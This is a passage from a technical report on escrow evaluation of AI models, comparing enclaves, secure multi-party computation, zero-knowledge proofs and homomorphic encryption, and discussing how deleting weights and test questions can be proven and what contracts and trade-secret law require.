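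If this kind of test were run on a proprietary model, an evaluator who records the activity of each layer might learn how many layers there are and how large they are, which the developer may want to hide. The Gemini pilot avoided this problem because AVERI needed only prompts and answers. For a test that records layer activity, the two sides would have to agree in much more detail on what could leave the enclave.

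Developers may also get their models working in enclaves for commercial reasons. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing private inference, after OpenAI and Anthropic had published white papers on the subject. Private inference uses enclaves to hide a customer's prompts from the company that runs the model. It isn't a double-blind evaluation, and an evaluator would still need to agree with the developer on which version to test and what to report. But a company that offered private inference would already have adapted its serving software to run in an enclave, and that software was one of the main obstacles in the Gemini pilot.

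## Can cryptography do the job without trusted hardware?

In the Gemini pilot, AVERI had to trust Intel's and NVIDIA's chips, and Google, which ran them. Cryptography could remove that dependence. Bricman's *Hashmarks* needed only a hash function, but it published the questions and could handle only short, exact answers. Three more powerful methods work on a whole language model. Secure multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption hide each side's material from the other but are still very slow. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a score is genuine, need much less computation than they used to, but they don't normally hide the questions from the developer.

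### Computing with random shares

Secure multi-party computation splits each secret number into shares that look random on their own. Suppose the developer and the evaluator each run a computer, and both computers keep only the last two digits of every result. To share 37, its owner gives one computer a random number, say 82, and the other 55, because 82 + 55 = 137, which ends in 37. Either share alone is consistent with any secret number from 0 to 99. The other side shares 25 in the same way, and each computer adds up the shares it holds.

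| Number | Developer's computer | Evaluator's computer | Last two digits of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 82 | 55 | 37 |
| 25 | 14 | 11 | 25 |
| Total | 96 | 66 | 62 |

The computers exchange only their totals, 96 and 66, and compute the answer, 62. Because this example has only two private numbers, each owner could subtract its own from 62 to find the other's. A real test would take billions of steps and reveal only the final score.

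Multiplication is harder, and a language model consists mostly of multiplying weights by numbers derived from the question. If a weight w has shares w₀ and w₁, and an input x has shares x₀ and x₁, then

w·x = w₀x₀ + w₀x₁ + w₁x₀ + w₁x₁

The two middle products combine shares from different computers, so neither computer can work them out alone. The usual solution is a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers a and b and their product c. The computers receive shares of all three before the test. They then reveal d = w − a and e = x − b, which disclose nothing because a and b are random, and use them to calculate shares of

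w·x = c + d·b + e·a + d·e

Each triple is safe to use only once, so a large model needs an enormous supply.

Between the multiplications, a model applies non-linear functions, such as softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities. These involve comparisons, exponentials and division, which are harder to compute on shared numbers. If one computer holds 82 and the other 55, checking whether the shared number is above 50 takes several rounds of messages, because the answer depends on both shares and on whether their sum passes 100. In *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) review 62 systems that run language models and similar models under cryptographic protection. They explain that matrix multiplication takes most of the time in ordinary use, but the non-linear steps take most of it when cryptography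 is used.

### What it costs to test a model this way

In 2024, Rajore and colleagues measured how much cryptographic protection slows evaluation in TRUCE, using two machines with one H100 each and a 24-gigabit connection between them. Llama2-7B took 12.27 seconds per sample with protection and 0.053 seconds without it, a slowdown of about 230 times. At that speed, the full test of 5,153 samples would take about 17.5 hours instead of less than five minutes. The test required about 199,000 GB of traffic, or 39 GB per sample. Over an ordinary 1-gigabit connection, the traffic alone would take about nine days, even if it were split evenly between the two directions.

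These figures probably leave out the preparation. TRUCE used Sigma, a system in which a third party, the dealer, creates random material in advance. Das and colleagues report that Sigma needs 255 to 419 GB of this material per query for models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, far more than TRUCE's 39 GB. The dealer never sees the weights or the questions, but it knows the random numbers that hide them, so it could expose one side's secrets if it colluded with the other. The fastest systems therefore still depend on an outsider, though a dealer requires much less trust than an escrow that holds both the weights and the questions.

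Progress since then has been modest. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) made Sigma's approach 1.24 to 1.50 times faster on BERT and GPT-style models, mainly by handling the non-linear steps more efficiently. A speedup of that size would cut TRUCE's 12.27 seconds to about 8 at best. According to Das and colleagues, the largest model run under full, conventional protection has stayed at 13 billion parameters since 2024, while the largest public models have passed a trillion. Their estimates for larger models, shown below, extrapolate from each system's published results.

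| System | Time per token, 7–13 billion parameters (published) | 70 billion (projected) | 405 billion (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma: two parties and a dealer, preparation excluded | 23–38 seconds | 115 seconds | 384 seconds |
| PUMA: three parties | 164 seconds | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| BumbleBee: two parties, partly homomorphic encryption | 832 seconds | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |

The systems make different security assumptions and ran on different hardware, so the table can't show which is best. Das and colleagues found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs in their review was directly comparable.

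At these speeds, the running time depends heavily on the type of test. On the Sigma projection, running a 405-billion-parameter model on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each answered with a single token, would take about four and a half days. An evaluator might accept that, but the dealer would have to supply about 4,900 terabytes of random material. If each answer were 500 tokens long, the run would take about six years on one pair of machines.

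TRUCE also assumes that both sides know the model's architecture and follow the protocol faithfully. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, 55 make the second assumption, which is hard to rely on when the developer has a financial stake in the score. Some protocols can detect cheating during the calculation, with extra overhead. But each side still chooses its own input, so a developer could follow every step correctly while using a different model from the one it sells.

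### Proving a score without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof can guard against that substitution. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights, runs the model, and produces a proof that those weights gave the stated result. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

To make the proof, the developer rewrites the model's calculation as equations between whole numbers, then shows that every intermediate value satisfies them. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the main techniques. A matrix multiplication is a set of long sums, and a procedure called sumcheck lets a verifier check a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random number, the developer answers with a short formula, and the remaining problem halves. A sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds, and a false total is very unlikely to pass them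 all. For non-linear functions, the developer proves that each input and output appears as a pair in an agreed table. In practice, a hash function usually generates the random numbers in place of the verifier, so the finished proof is a file that people can check later.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto et al., 2024) applies this to test scores. The system makes a proof for each question and combines the proofs into a certificate for the whole test. With an additional proof, the developer can publish the accuracy without revealing the model's individual answers. A customer who later doubts that the developer is still serving the tested model can ask for a proof of a particular answer and compare the weights' fingerprint with the one in the certificate.

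Proving one token from a version of nanoGPT with only 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds, about 46 minutes. Some tests also require proving more than the model's own computation. HumanEval, for instance, grades the code that a model writes by running it. To prove a HumanEval score without publishing that code, the developer would also have to prove that the code was run correctly.

For an escrow evaluation, the bigger problem is that the developer sees the questions, because it has to run the model on them and record every intermediate value to produce a proof. South and colleagues suggest that a company or regulator could keep a benchmark off the internet and publish only its hash. This would hide the questions from the public, but not from whoever computes the proof. Bucknall and colleagues make the same objection to this and another proposal for zero-knowledge audits.

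*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which the auditor first chooses what to measure, the developer then commits to its weights, and the auditor sends the test text last. The developer can't train the committed model on the test questions, but it can train its next model on them, so the procedure suits only questions that the auditor is willing to use only once.

### Proofs have become much cheaper

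In November 2025, *DiFR* repeated an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take 18 days. The estimate used figures for zkLLM, a 2024 system, and assumed that every token would need a separate proof of the model's whole calculation. Newer systems can prove an entire answer at once.

In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, at a cost of about 6.4 cents. Proving still took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model with the same software. *Sable* also describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that hides the weights and works on a 400.7-billion-parameter Llama 4 model. By default, each FlashProve proof covers one token, the model's top choice after 1,024 tokens of text. In *Maverick*, Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026) report that a single proof takes 58.8 seconds on an H100, plus about 21 seconds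 to verify. Solberg's figures work out at about 9 seconds per proof in batches of 24.

| System | Model | What one proof covers | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | One token | 2,781 seconds |
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama 2, 13 billion | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds |
| *zkLLMPoT*, 2026 | 13 billion | The main operations in one pass over 512 tokens | 131 seconds |
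| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4, 400.7 billion | The next token after 1,024 tokens | 58.8 seconds alone, about 9 in batches |
| *Sable*, 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |

The hardware differs, and the *zkLLMPoT* figure is a sum of measurements and estimates for separate operations rather than the timing of a complete proof, but these differences are far too small to explain the improvement. At FlashProve's batch speed, proving the answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions on a 400-billion-parameter model would take about two and a half hours on one H100. The computation required is no longer a good reason to dismiss proofs for tests like this.

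Long answers from a secret model remain harder. *Sable* can prove them, but each proof leaks a little about the calculation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. He recommends *Sable* for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve can check every token of a stored answer, but its standard is looser than requiring each token to be the model's top choice. It doesn't check random sampling, which most chatbots use to pick their words, and it can't detect whether someone has cut an answer short.

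Both systems also prove the score of a modified model, because a proof needs exact whole-number arithmetic. Commercial models calculate with rounded decimals, and the last digits can change with the hardware or with how many requests run together. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions in a standard text. Test scores changed less. Whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU and within 1.7 on GSM8K. An evaluator could measure this gap on public questions before relying on a proved score. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) proposes to avoid the gap by proving the ordinary decimal calculation, within set limits on rounding.

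### Calculating on encrypted questions

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on numbers it can't read. For example, someone encrypts 3 and 4 and sends the encrypted numbers to another computer, which adds them without the key. The owner of the key then decrypts the answer and gets 7.

The evaluator would hold the key, encrypt the questions and send them to the developer. The developer would run the model on the encrypted questions and return encrypted answers for the evaluator to decrypt and grade. The developer would see neither the questions nor the answers. The weights would never leave the developer's machines, which would avoid Bricman's main worry about an escrow. However, the developer would have to answer requests it couldn't read, which Anthropic's retention rule is meant to prevent. The evaluator would also have no proof of which model had answered.

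The encryption supports only addition and multiplication, so the developer has to replace functions such as softmax with approximations built from those two operations. The computer can also do only a limited number of multiplications in a row before it has to refresh the encrypted data through a slow procedure called bootstrapping. A language model has dozens of layers, so bootstrapping has to be repeated many times.

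According to Das and colleagues' figures, the homomorphic system NEXUS takes 52 seconds per token for a model with 7–13 billion parameters when it processes 32 queries together on four A100 GPUs. A single query takes about 28 minutes per token. An evaluator usually has many questions ready at once, so the batched figure is the relevant one. At 405 billion parameters, the projected time is 44 minutes per token even with batching, so 1,000 one-token answers would take about a month.

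Recent work has concentrated on getting complete models to run. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built Themis, an open-source system that ran all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B on a 128-token input using a single H100. *Cachemir* (2026) adapts the method to generating text and was also tested on models up to Llama-3-8B. This is useful progress, but Llama-3-8B is still about a hundred times smaller than a trillion-parameter model.

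### How the three methods compare

| | Secure multi-party computation | Zero-knowledge proof | Homomorphic encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | Both sides together | Developer | Developer |
| Are the questions hidden from the developer? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Are the weights hidden from the evaluator? | Yes, but usually not the architecture | Yes, if the proof is fully zero-knowledge, but usually not the architecture | Yes |
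| What it proves | Nothing about which model the developer supplied | That the committed model gave the result | Nothing about which model the developer ran |
| Example of current cost | 23–38 seconds per token at 7–13 billion parameters, plus hundreds of gigabytes of prepared material | About 9 seconds per proved token at 400 billion | 52 seconds per token at 7–13 billion, in batches of 32 |
| What the parties have to assume, besides sound cryptography | Both follow the protocol, and any dealer stays independent | The developer won't train on the questions, and the whole-number model behaves like the commercial one | The developer runs the promised model, and the evaluator protects its key |

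Combining methods could provide both secrecy and proof. *PrivaDE* (2025), a system for assessing datasets before a sale, pairs zero-knowledge proofs with a two-party computation that can withstand cheating. Doing this for a large language model would add the time needed for a proof to a calculation that is already too slow. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes a check that uses Sigma's protection to help detect a substituted model. For one pass of Llama-2-7B, this check is about 15 times faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but its guarantee is weaker.

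Generating a zero-knowledge proof inside an enclave may be more practical today. The enclave would keep the questions from the developer, and the proof would tie the score to published commitments to the model and the test. Someone who broke the enclave with an attack like TEE.fail could still read both sides' files, but the proof would prevent them from faking a score.

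## Can anyone prove that data has been deleted?

Cryptography can prove that a computer did a calculation correctly, but it can't prove that nobody kept a copy of a file. Copying a file doesn't change it, and the copy works as well as the original. Suppose an intermediary secretly copies a model's weights, then deletes the original. It can still send the developer every message an honest intermediary would send, so the developer can't tell from the messages whether a copy remains.

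*Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) notes two possible exceptions. The holder may be able to prove deletion if it has a known, limited amount of storage, since a secret copy would take up room, or if the data is in quantum states, which no general method can copy. For ordinary data, *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* (2020) explains that a deletion certificate can show at most that the holder deleted one copy.

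*Deleting Secret Data with Public Verifiability* (Hao, Clarke and Zorzo, 2014) points out that existing deletion programs return only "success" or "failure", so the user has to trust the answer. The problem is worse when the program runs inside a security chip whose code the user can't read. The paper's protocol combines encryption, a zero-knowledge proof and digital signatures to let outsiders check more of the chip's work, an approach it calls "trust-but-verify". However, the protocol can't reveal a copy that someone made before the data reached the chip.

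Even an honest intermediary needs a definition of deletion. Garg and colleagues define it by comparing two situations, one in which a user sends data and later asks for its deletion, and one in which the user never sends anything. The data holder complies if its memory and everything it has sent to others look the same, or nearly the same, in both. An escrow evaluation could never meet this standard exactly, because the score depends on the model and the questions, so the parties would have to exempt the agreed result.

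The definition is still useful for finding traces that remain after deletion. Garg and colleagues give the example of a deleted file that leaves a gap in memory, which shows how big the file was. Similarly, a storage bill could reveal a model's secret size. To meet the definition, the holder must also track where it puts each piece of data and what it derives from that data. But the definition is only a guide for honest holders. *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy* (2022) confirms that formal definitions of this kind have to assume honesty unless the holder has quantum memory.

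### Destroying the key instead of the data

The ordinary delete command usually removes a file's directory entry and marks the space as free, but leaves the contents in place. Overwriting the contents is better but can miss some of them. The US government's draft guidance on erasing storage, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, July 2025), warns that flash drives have spare cells and move data around to even out wear, so a user's commands may never reach some of the old data. It also advises against the old practice of overwriting a drive many times (up to 39 in some procedures), because this adds very little protection. Cloud customers can't reach the physical drives.

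Cryptographic erasure avoids these problems. The owner encrypts the data before storing it and later destroys the key. *Policy-based Secure Deletion* (Cachin, Haralambiev and colleagues) traces the idea to Boneh and Lipton, who published it in 1996. A typical key is 32 bytes. Destroying it takes a fraction of a second and makes 2 TB of weights and every encrypted backup unreadable.

The task is then to destroy every copy of the key. Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft recommends the method only if:

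- the owner encrypted all the data before storing it
- the owner knows where the device keeps the key and can erase that place
- the owner can erase every other copy of the key, including backups and copies held by someone else

Encryption software often keeps its keys in ordinary files, which makes the last two conditions hard to check. In that case the draft advises using a second method as well.

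Chandramouli and Hibbard's final version came out in September 2025 and replaced the 2014 edition. NIST (2025) reports that it adds guidance on erasing keys and on when an organisation may rely on keys managed outside the device. For most other methods, it now refers readers to outside standards, mainly IEEE 2883. IEEE 2883.2, which covers cloud and virtual storage, was still under development when the storage industry association SNIA listed it in *Storage Security Shake Up*. An escrow that rents cloud machines would have to work without that standard for now.

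Cachin and colleagues show how to organise the keys so that an owner can delete one group of files without re-encrypting any others. They assume a small memory that the owner can reliably erase, and treat all other storage as permanent and open to attackers. The small memory holds a master key, which unlocks the keys to different groups of files. To delete one group, the owner replaces the master key with one that no longer unlocks that group's key. The owner can also set conditions, and in one example a group of files is deleted only after an auditor has agreed. An escrow could use a similar rule to keep both deposits until the developer and the evaluator accept the score.

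Adding more proofs doesn't remove the need to protect the keys. *Provable Co-Owned Data Deletion with Zero-Residuals and Verifiability in Multi-Cloud Environment* (Darwish, Markatou and Smaragdakis, 2025) describes a system in which cloud providers overwrite expired data and produce a proof based on a tree of hashes. The proof shows that a provider's official copy has changed, but not that the provider has no unofficial copy. The system therefore keeps the keys in tamper-resistant hardware, so that a stray copy of the encrypted data is useless. This depends on trusting the hardware's makers, and the design also assumes that the cloud providers don't collude.

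In an escrow evaluation, cryptographic erasure works well against forgotten backups but offers little protection against a dishonest intermediary. An intermediary without an enclave has to decrypt both deposits to run the test, and it could copy the decrypted files or the key while doing so. Each depositor should also encrypt its files with a key made for that one evaluation and destroy its own copy of the key afterwards, because a thief who later found the key could read any surviving encrypted copy of the files.

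### Encrypted copies can outlast the encryption

Cryptographic erasure leaves the encrypted data in place, so it protects the data only as long as the encryption is secure. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms. They said the weaknesses weren't an immediate threat to the public and didn't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum algorithms faster. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that researchers expect the attacks to improve.

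In a deposit, a symmetric cipher such as AES normally encrypts the files, and a public-key method protects the cipher's secret key. NIST's post-quantum standards replace the public-key method, so the advice to adopt them suggests that the weaknesses are in that method, although neither company has confirmed it. If so, someone who had recorded the upload might one day recover the secret key and read the files without breaking AES, even if the parties had destroyed every copy of the key.

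AES itself looks safer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a better attack on AES, but the attack works only on a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real cipher and doesn't affect any system in use.

An intermediary can re-encrypt only the copies it knows about. How much this matters depends on how long the data stays sensitive. A model's weights may lose most of their commercial value in a few years, but a question that contains useful information about a biological weapon could be dangerous for decades. An escrow that accepts such questions should use post-quantum encryption from the first deposit. It should also delete the encrypted files after destroying the keys, even though in theory it doesn't need to.

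### Filling the memory with random data

Proofs of secure erasure use the exception for limited storage. Researchers developed them to clear malicious software from cheap devices, such as sensors, that have no security hardware. In the earliest version, which Perito and Tsudik published in 2010, a verifier sends the device as much random data as its memory can hold. The device must then show that it has stored all the data. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that has stored it all has no room left for its old contents.

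The verifier can check by asking for randomly chosen blocks of the data. If the device has kept a fraction f of its memory for old contents, the same fraction of the random data is missing. The chance that it answers r questions correctly is then about

(1 − f)ʳ

A device that kept 10% of its memory would pass 71 rounds with a probability of about 0.9⁷¹ ≈ 0.0006.

But the device could pass the random data on to another computer, which would store it and supply the answers. Early protocols assumed that the device had no outside help. Trujillo-Rasua (2019), in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers*, explains that researchers meant to enforce this by jamming the radio signals of nearby devices, which doesn't always work and may be illegal. The same paper proves that some restriction on outside help is unavoidable, because under standard assumptions no protocol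 is secure if the other computer can be arbitrarily close to the verifier.

Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, replaced isolation with a stopwatch. The verifier times each answer and rejects any that take too long. If a signal travels at speed c, an answer that arrives after time t can have come from no further away than

d = ct / 2

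With a limit of one microsecond, answers from a helper more than about 150 metres away will arrive too late, even if the signals travel at the speed of light. In one of the three protocols, the verifier sends enough random data to fill the device's memory. In the other two, it sends only a short starting value, from which the device computes the data that fills the memory. This computation is slow enough that a device that has thrown away part of the result can't recreate it in time.

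Timing works less well in a data centre, where the helper could be the next server in the rack. A signal can travel through 10 metres of optical fibre and back in about 0.1 microseconds, while a flash drive typically takes tens of microseconds to read a block. The verifier would have to allow for the drive's delay, so the extra time needed to reach the helper could easily go unnoticed.

The experiments so far have been very small. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, tested seven protocols on three microcontrollers (small, cheap processors), with a laptop about a metre away as the verifier. They erased 2 KB on two devices and up to 8 KB on the third. The table gives the 8 KB results with the fastest hash function for each protocol.

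| Protocol | Share of memory it is meant to erase | Has to assume no outside help? | Total time for 8 KB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvelas and Kiayias, 2014 | 1/32 | Yes | 1.3 seconds |
| Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs, 2011 | All | Yes | 1.9 seconds |
| Bursuc and colleagues, 2024, light version | 90% | No | 7.2 seconds |
| Bursuc and colleagues, 2024, graph version | 90% | No | 8.7 seconds |
| Perito and Tsudik, 2010 | All, but without a formal proof | Yes | 23.2 seconds |
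| Karame and Li, 2015 | All, but without a formal proof | Yes | 23.3 seconds |
| Bursuc and colleagues, 2024, random-data version | 90% | No | 29.7 seconds |

The 90% figures are for 71 timed rounds and a 0.1% chance that a cheating device passes. Reaching 99% would take hundreds of rounds. The speed ranking also varied by device. The random-data version was slowest in the table because its messages passed through a complicated Bluetooth system, but with a simpler Bluetooth module it was one of the faster protocols.

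Gil-Pons and colleagues measured how fast their programs erased a fixed block of memory and didn't try to clear a whole device. The largest block was 8 KB, on a chip with 88 KB of memory for data. They point out that these protocols are designed to remove malicious software, not to prevent forensic recovery of the old data.

An escrow would have far more to erase. Suppose it has 10 petabytes (PB) of storage and the verifier can send random data at 100 gigabits per second:

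10 PB = 8 × 10¹⁶ bits

8 × 10¹⁶ bits ÷ 10¹¹ bits per second = 800,000 seconds ≈ 9.3 days

A 90% guarantee would then be almost worthless, because the remaining 1 PB could hold 500 copies of a 2 TB model. The verifier could do better by checking more blocks. With the formula above, about 35,000 random checks would detect the space taken by a single hidden copy of the model 99.9% of the time. A 5 MB set of test questions is much easier to hide, and the same confidence would require about 14 billion checks.

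Even a perfect result would cover only the storage the verifier knows about. The intermediary could have copied the questions to a memory stick before the proof began, and the protocol would not reveal it.

The method might still be useful for cleaning a single machine between evaluations. A 100-gigabit connection could fill the 2.3 TB of memory on eight B300 processors in about three minutes. The verifier would have to disconnect the machine from everything else and account for its drives and any other parts that store data. The evidence of deletion would be much stronger if the machine had also been disconnected throughout the evaluation, but most of the assurance would then come from the isolation.

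### Making sure that no copy can leave

With an enclave, the parties can check before the test that the intermediary will never have a readable copy, so it doesn't have to prove afterwards that it kept none. Each side gives its key only to an enclave whose attestation it has checked, whose software can release only the agreed result, and whose own keys disappear at shutdown.

The operator may still have the encrypted deposits, the encrypted disk and a copy of the encrypted memory. It doesn't have to delete them, because it has no key to decrypt them. This is cryptographic erasure again, but here the intermediary's staff could never access any of the keys its machine used.

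The Gemini pilot that Trask and colleagues describe relied on this argument. Each side could keep the attestation, the source code and a record of when it released its key, and show them to an auditor later. These records would be better evidence than a certificate written after the event, because they don't depend on the intermediary's honesty.

The shutdown needs more care than it usually gets, because an attestation doesn't show that the enclave has stopped. The host controls when an enclave gets processor time, so a dishonest operator could freeze it just before shutdown. The data would still be encrypted, but the operator would have more time to attack it. The software could sign a final message once it had erased its secrets, and both sides could send someone to watch the machine being powered off. They should also check that nobody can move the running enclave to another machine, and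 that its software doesn't encrypt stored data with a key that the chip could generate again later.

The agreed result could also leak the model, even if its size is limited, because a few kilobytes of scores can easily hold a 32-byte key. If the evaluator's code hid the key to the weights in its results, anyone with those results and a copy of the developer's encrypted upload could read the whole model. The part of the enclave that handles keys therefore has to be separate from the code that runs the test, and that code must have no access to it.

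Proof of deletion also depends on the hardware. If a machine's owner forged its attestation with the TEE.fail attack, the owner could copy the files as soon as they arrived, and shutting the machine down later wouldn't delete those copies. But the hardware only has to be secure while the enclave is running. If the enclave was genuine and nobody broke into it during that time, an attacker can't use a flaw discovered a year later to recover the key, because it no longer exists. Once the key is gone, only the encryption protects the secrets.

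### Destroying the drives

An escrow without an enclave could get some of the same assurance by running the test on a machine with no network connection, in a guarded room with both sides watching, and then destroying the drives. NIST's draft lists burning, melting, shredding and similar methods. It advises against shredding or pulverising drives that hold anything but the least sensitive data, because modern drives store data so densely that a small fragment may still be readable. It also warns that shooting a hole through a drive may leave parts of it readable.

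Physical destruction is convincing because anyone can see that the drive is gone. But a destroyed drive, or a certificate of its destruction, is evidence only about that drive. The guards and the lack of a network connection show that there was no other copy. Most cloud customers can't ask the provider to destroy their drives, because they share them with other customers.

### Quantum certificates of deletion

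Quantum physics offers an exception to the copying argument. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) compares its method to a locked safe. If Bob returns Alice's safe without having had the key, she knows he can't read the contents, even if he gets the key later.

The sender stores random bits in quantum particles and uses some of these bits to encrypt the message. Each particle can be measured in two ways, but only one of them reads its bit reliably. The first way works for the bits that protect the message, and the second works for check bits mixed in among them. The receiver doesn't know which particles are which. To delete the message, the receiver measures all the particles in the second way, which destroys the bits that protect the message, and sends back the results. The sender then confirms that the check bits are right.

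Later work has made the method more general. *Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2022) shows how to add it to many existing types of encryption. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026) describes a version that lets a customer upload the data from an ordinary computer, though the server still needs quantum hardware.

Better quantum hardware wouldn't make certified deletion sufficient for an escrow, because the intermediary would have the key. *Enhanced Security of Public Key Encryption with Certified Deletion* (2025) points out that a dishonest receiver can read the secret first and still produce a valid certificate. An intermediary has to read the questions and the weights to run the test, unless it calculates on encrypted data, which is still too slow for large models. Certified deletion would suit a deposit that nobody opened, such as one for a cancelled evaluation.

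### What deletion can't reach

Some copies are in people's memories. An auditor who checks 100 questions for mistakes will remember a few of them, and an engineer may remember questions that appear in an error message. People forget most of what they read, so this does little harm to a test with thousands of routine questions. It matters more when a single question contains a dangerous idea, and the only real protection is to let fewer people see it.

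Logs are easier to erase but harder to find. Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft assumes that an organisation already knows where its sensitive information is, and warns that an organisation without this knowledge will probably lose control of some of it. This is another reason to prefer confinement, because no one has to find and erase readable data in a monitoring system that never received it.

A model that has already trained on the questions is a much harder case. Erasing the file doesn't change the weights, and the model may still be able to recite the answers. The obvious remedy is machine unlearning, which tries to remove the effect of particular training examples from a finished model. The surest method is to train the model again from the start without those examples, which would be extremely expensive for a leading model. A cheaper method, amnesiac unlearning, keeps a record of how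 each example changed the weights during training and subtracts those changes:

θ′ = θ − (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₑ)

Here θ is the set of weights, and Δ₁ to Δₑ are the changes the example caused in each of the e passes through the training data. The result is approximate because those changes also affected what the model learned from later examples.

Nobody can tell from a model's weights whether an example has been deleted. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) cites research showing that a model can end up with the same weights whether or not a particular example was in its training data. Under the paper's scheme, the developer instead proves that it followed an agreed procedure. It first proves that it trained the model on a particular dataset. After a deletion request, it proves that it ran the agreed unlearning method and that the example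 isn't in the new dataset. The paper tests the scheme on linear and logistic regression and on simple neural networks, all tiny compared with a language model.

Even if such proofs worked on the largest models, they wouldn't make a leaked test usable again. The evaluator would have to tell the developer which examples the model should unlearn, which would reveal any questions that hadn't leaked. Sending only hashes would avoid this, but a hash matches only identical text, so it would miss the altered questions that Balloccu and colleagues warned about.

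A dishonest developer could also easily get around the proof by adding the same question to its training data again under a different identifier. Eisenhofer and colleagues don't address this problem in their system, because it is hard to tell such a resubmission from one by an honest user who happens to have the same data. The proof also covers only one line of models. The developer could keep an older version, train another model on the first one's answers, or use the questions to decide what to train its next model on.

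A test measures ability on questions the developer had no chance to prepare for. If the questions leak, proving that a model has unlearned them doesn't undo the developer's chance to prepare, so the evaluator has to retire them and write new ones.

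## What do contracts and law require, and when do they forbid deletion?

Since no technical proof can rule out a hidden copy, the developer and the evaluator also need a contract with the intermediary. The contract lets them sue the intermediary if a copy turns up, but it can't override a court order or statute that forbids deletion. In May 2025, for example, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep chats it had promised users it would delete.

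### What the contract can promise

A non-disclosure agreement limits who may see the material and what they may use it for. In an escrow evaluation, it should cover the deposited model and test set, as well as the model's answers, the logs and the error messages. A return-or-destroy clause sets out what happens to the material when the test ends. Both owners still have their originals, so the clause should require destruction rather than return.

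Standard clauses usually have two exceptions. The recipient may leave copies in automatic backups until the system overwrites them, and its lawyers may keep one archive copy as evidence of what it received. These exceptions do little harm when the secret is a business plan that will soon be out of date, but an archive copy of a model's weights contains the whole model. An escrow contract should drop the archive exception and keep readable deposits out of backups.

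The contract can also require a certificate of destruction, a named officer's statement that the intermediary has destroyed everything. The certificate proves that somebody made this statement and is answerable if it is false. In 2015 Facebook learned that a researcher had passed its users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, and it demanded and received certificates that everyone involved had destroyed the data. Facebook hired forensic auditors only after announcing in March 2018 that, according to new reports, some of the data still existed.

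A useful certificate would list the fingerprints of the deposited files, the machines and drives that held them, the keys, the method and time of destruction, and anything the intermediary kept. A false statement about a particular drive is easier to expose than a false general assurance.

Audit rights let the owners check for themselves, and are more useful before the test than after it. An auditor who visits beforehand can confirm that nobody has connected the machine to a backup system. The auditor must be independent of both sides, because one who worked for the developer might see the questions.

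If a model leaks anyway, money may not repair the harm. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them and accepted a licence. About a week later somebody posted them online. Meta could ask websites to remove copies, but it couldn't make the weights secret again.

The developer would also have to prove where the leak came from, but a copy stolen from the escrow is identical to one stolen from the developer's own servers. The developer could mark the deposited copy with tiny changes to its weights, but then its fingerprint would no longer match that of the model customers use. Even a developer that won its case might collect little. Service contracts often cap the supplier's liability, and a small nonprofit couldn't pay for a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train.

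An evaluator has a similar problem, because it can work out the cost of writing new questions but not how much it loses when new scores can't be compared with old ones. The contract can fix damages in advance, although US courts won't enforce a sum far above any loss the parties could reasonably have expected.

### What counts as reasonable secrecy?

Trade-secret law gives the owners rights beyond the contract, including against someone who buys a copy knowing it is stolen. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act and the EU's Trade Secrets Directive both require the owner to have taken reasonable steps to keep the information secret. Depositing the weights with an intermediary doesn't end this protection if the intermediary has a duty of confidence, but it can if there is no such duty. The US Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that an owner loses trade-secret rights by disclosing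 the secret to people who have no obligation to protect it.

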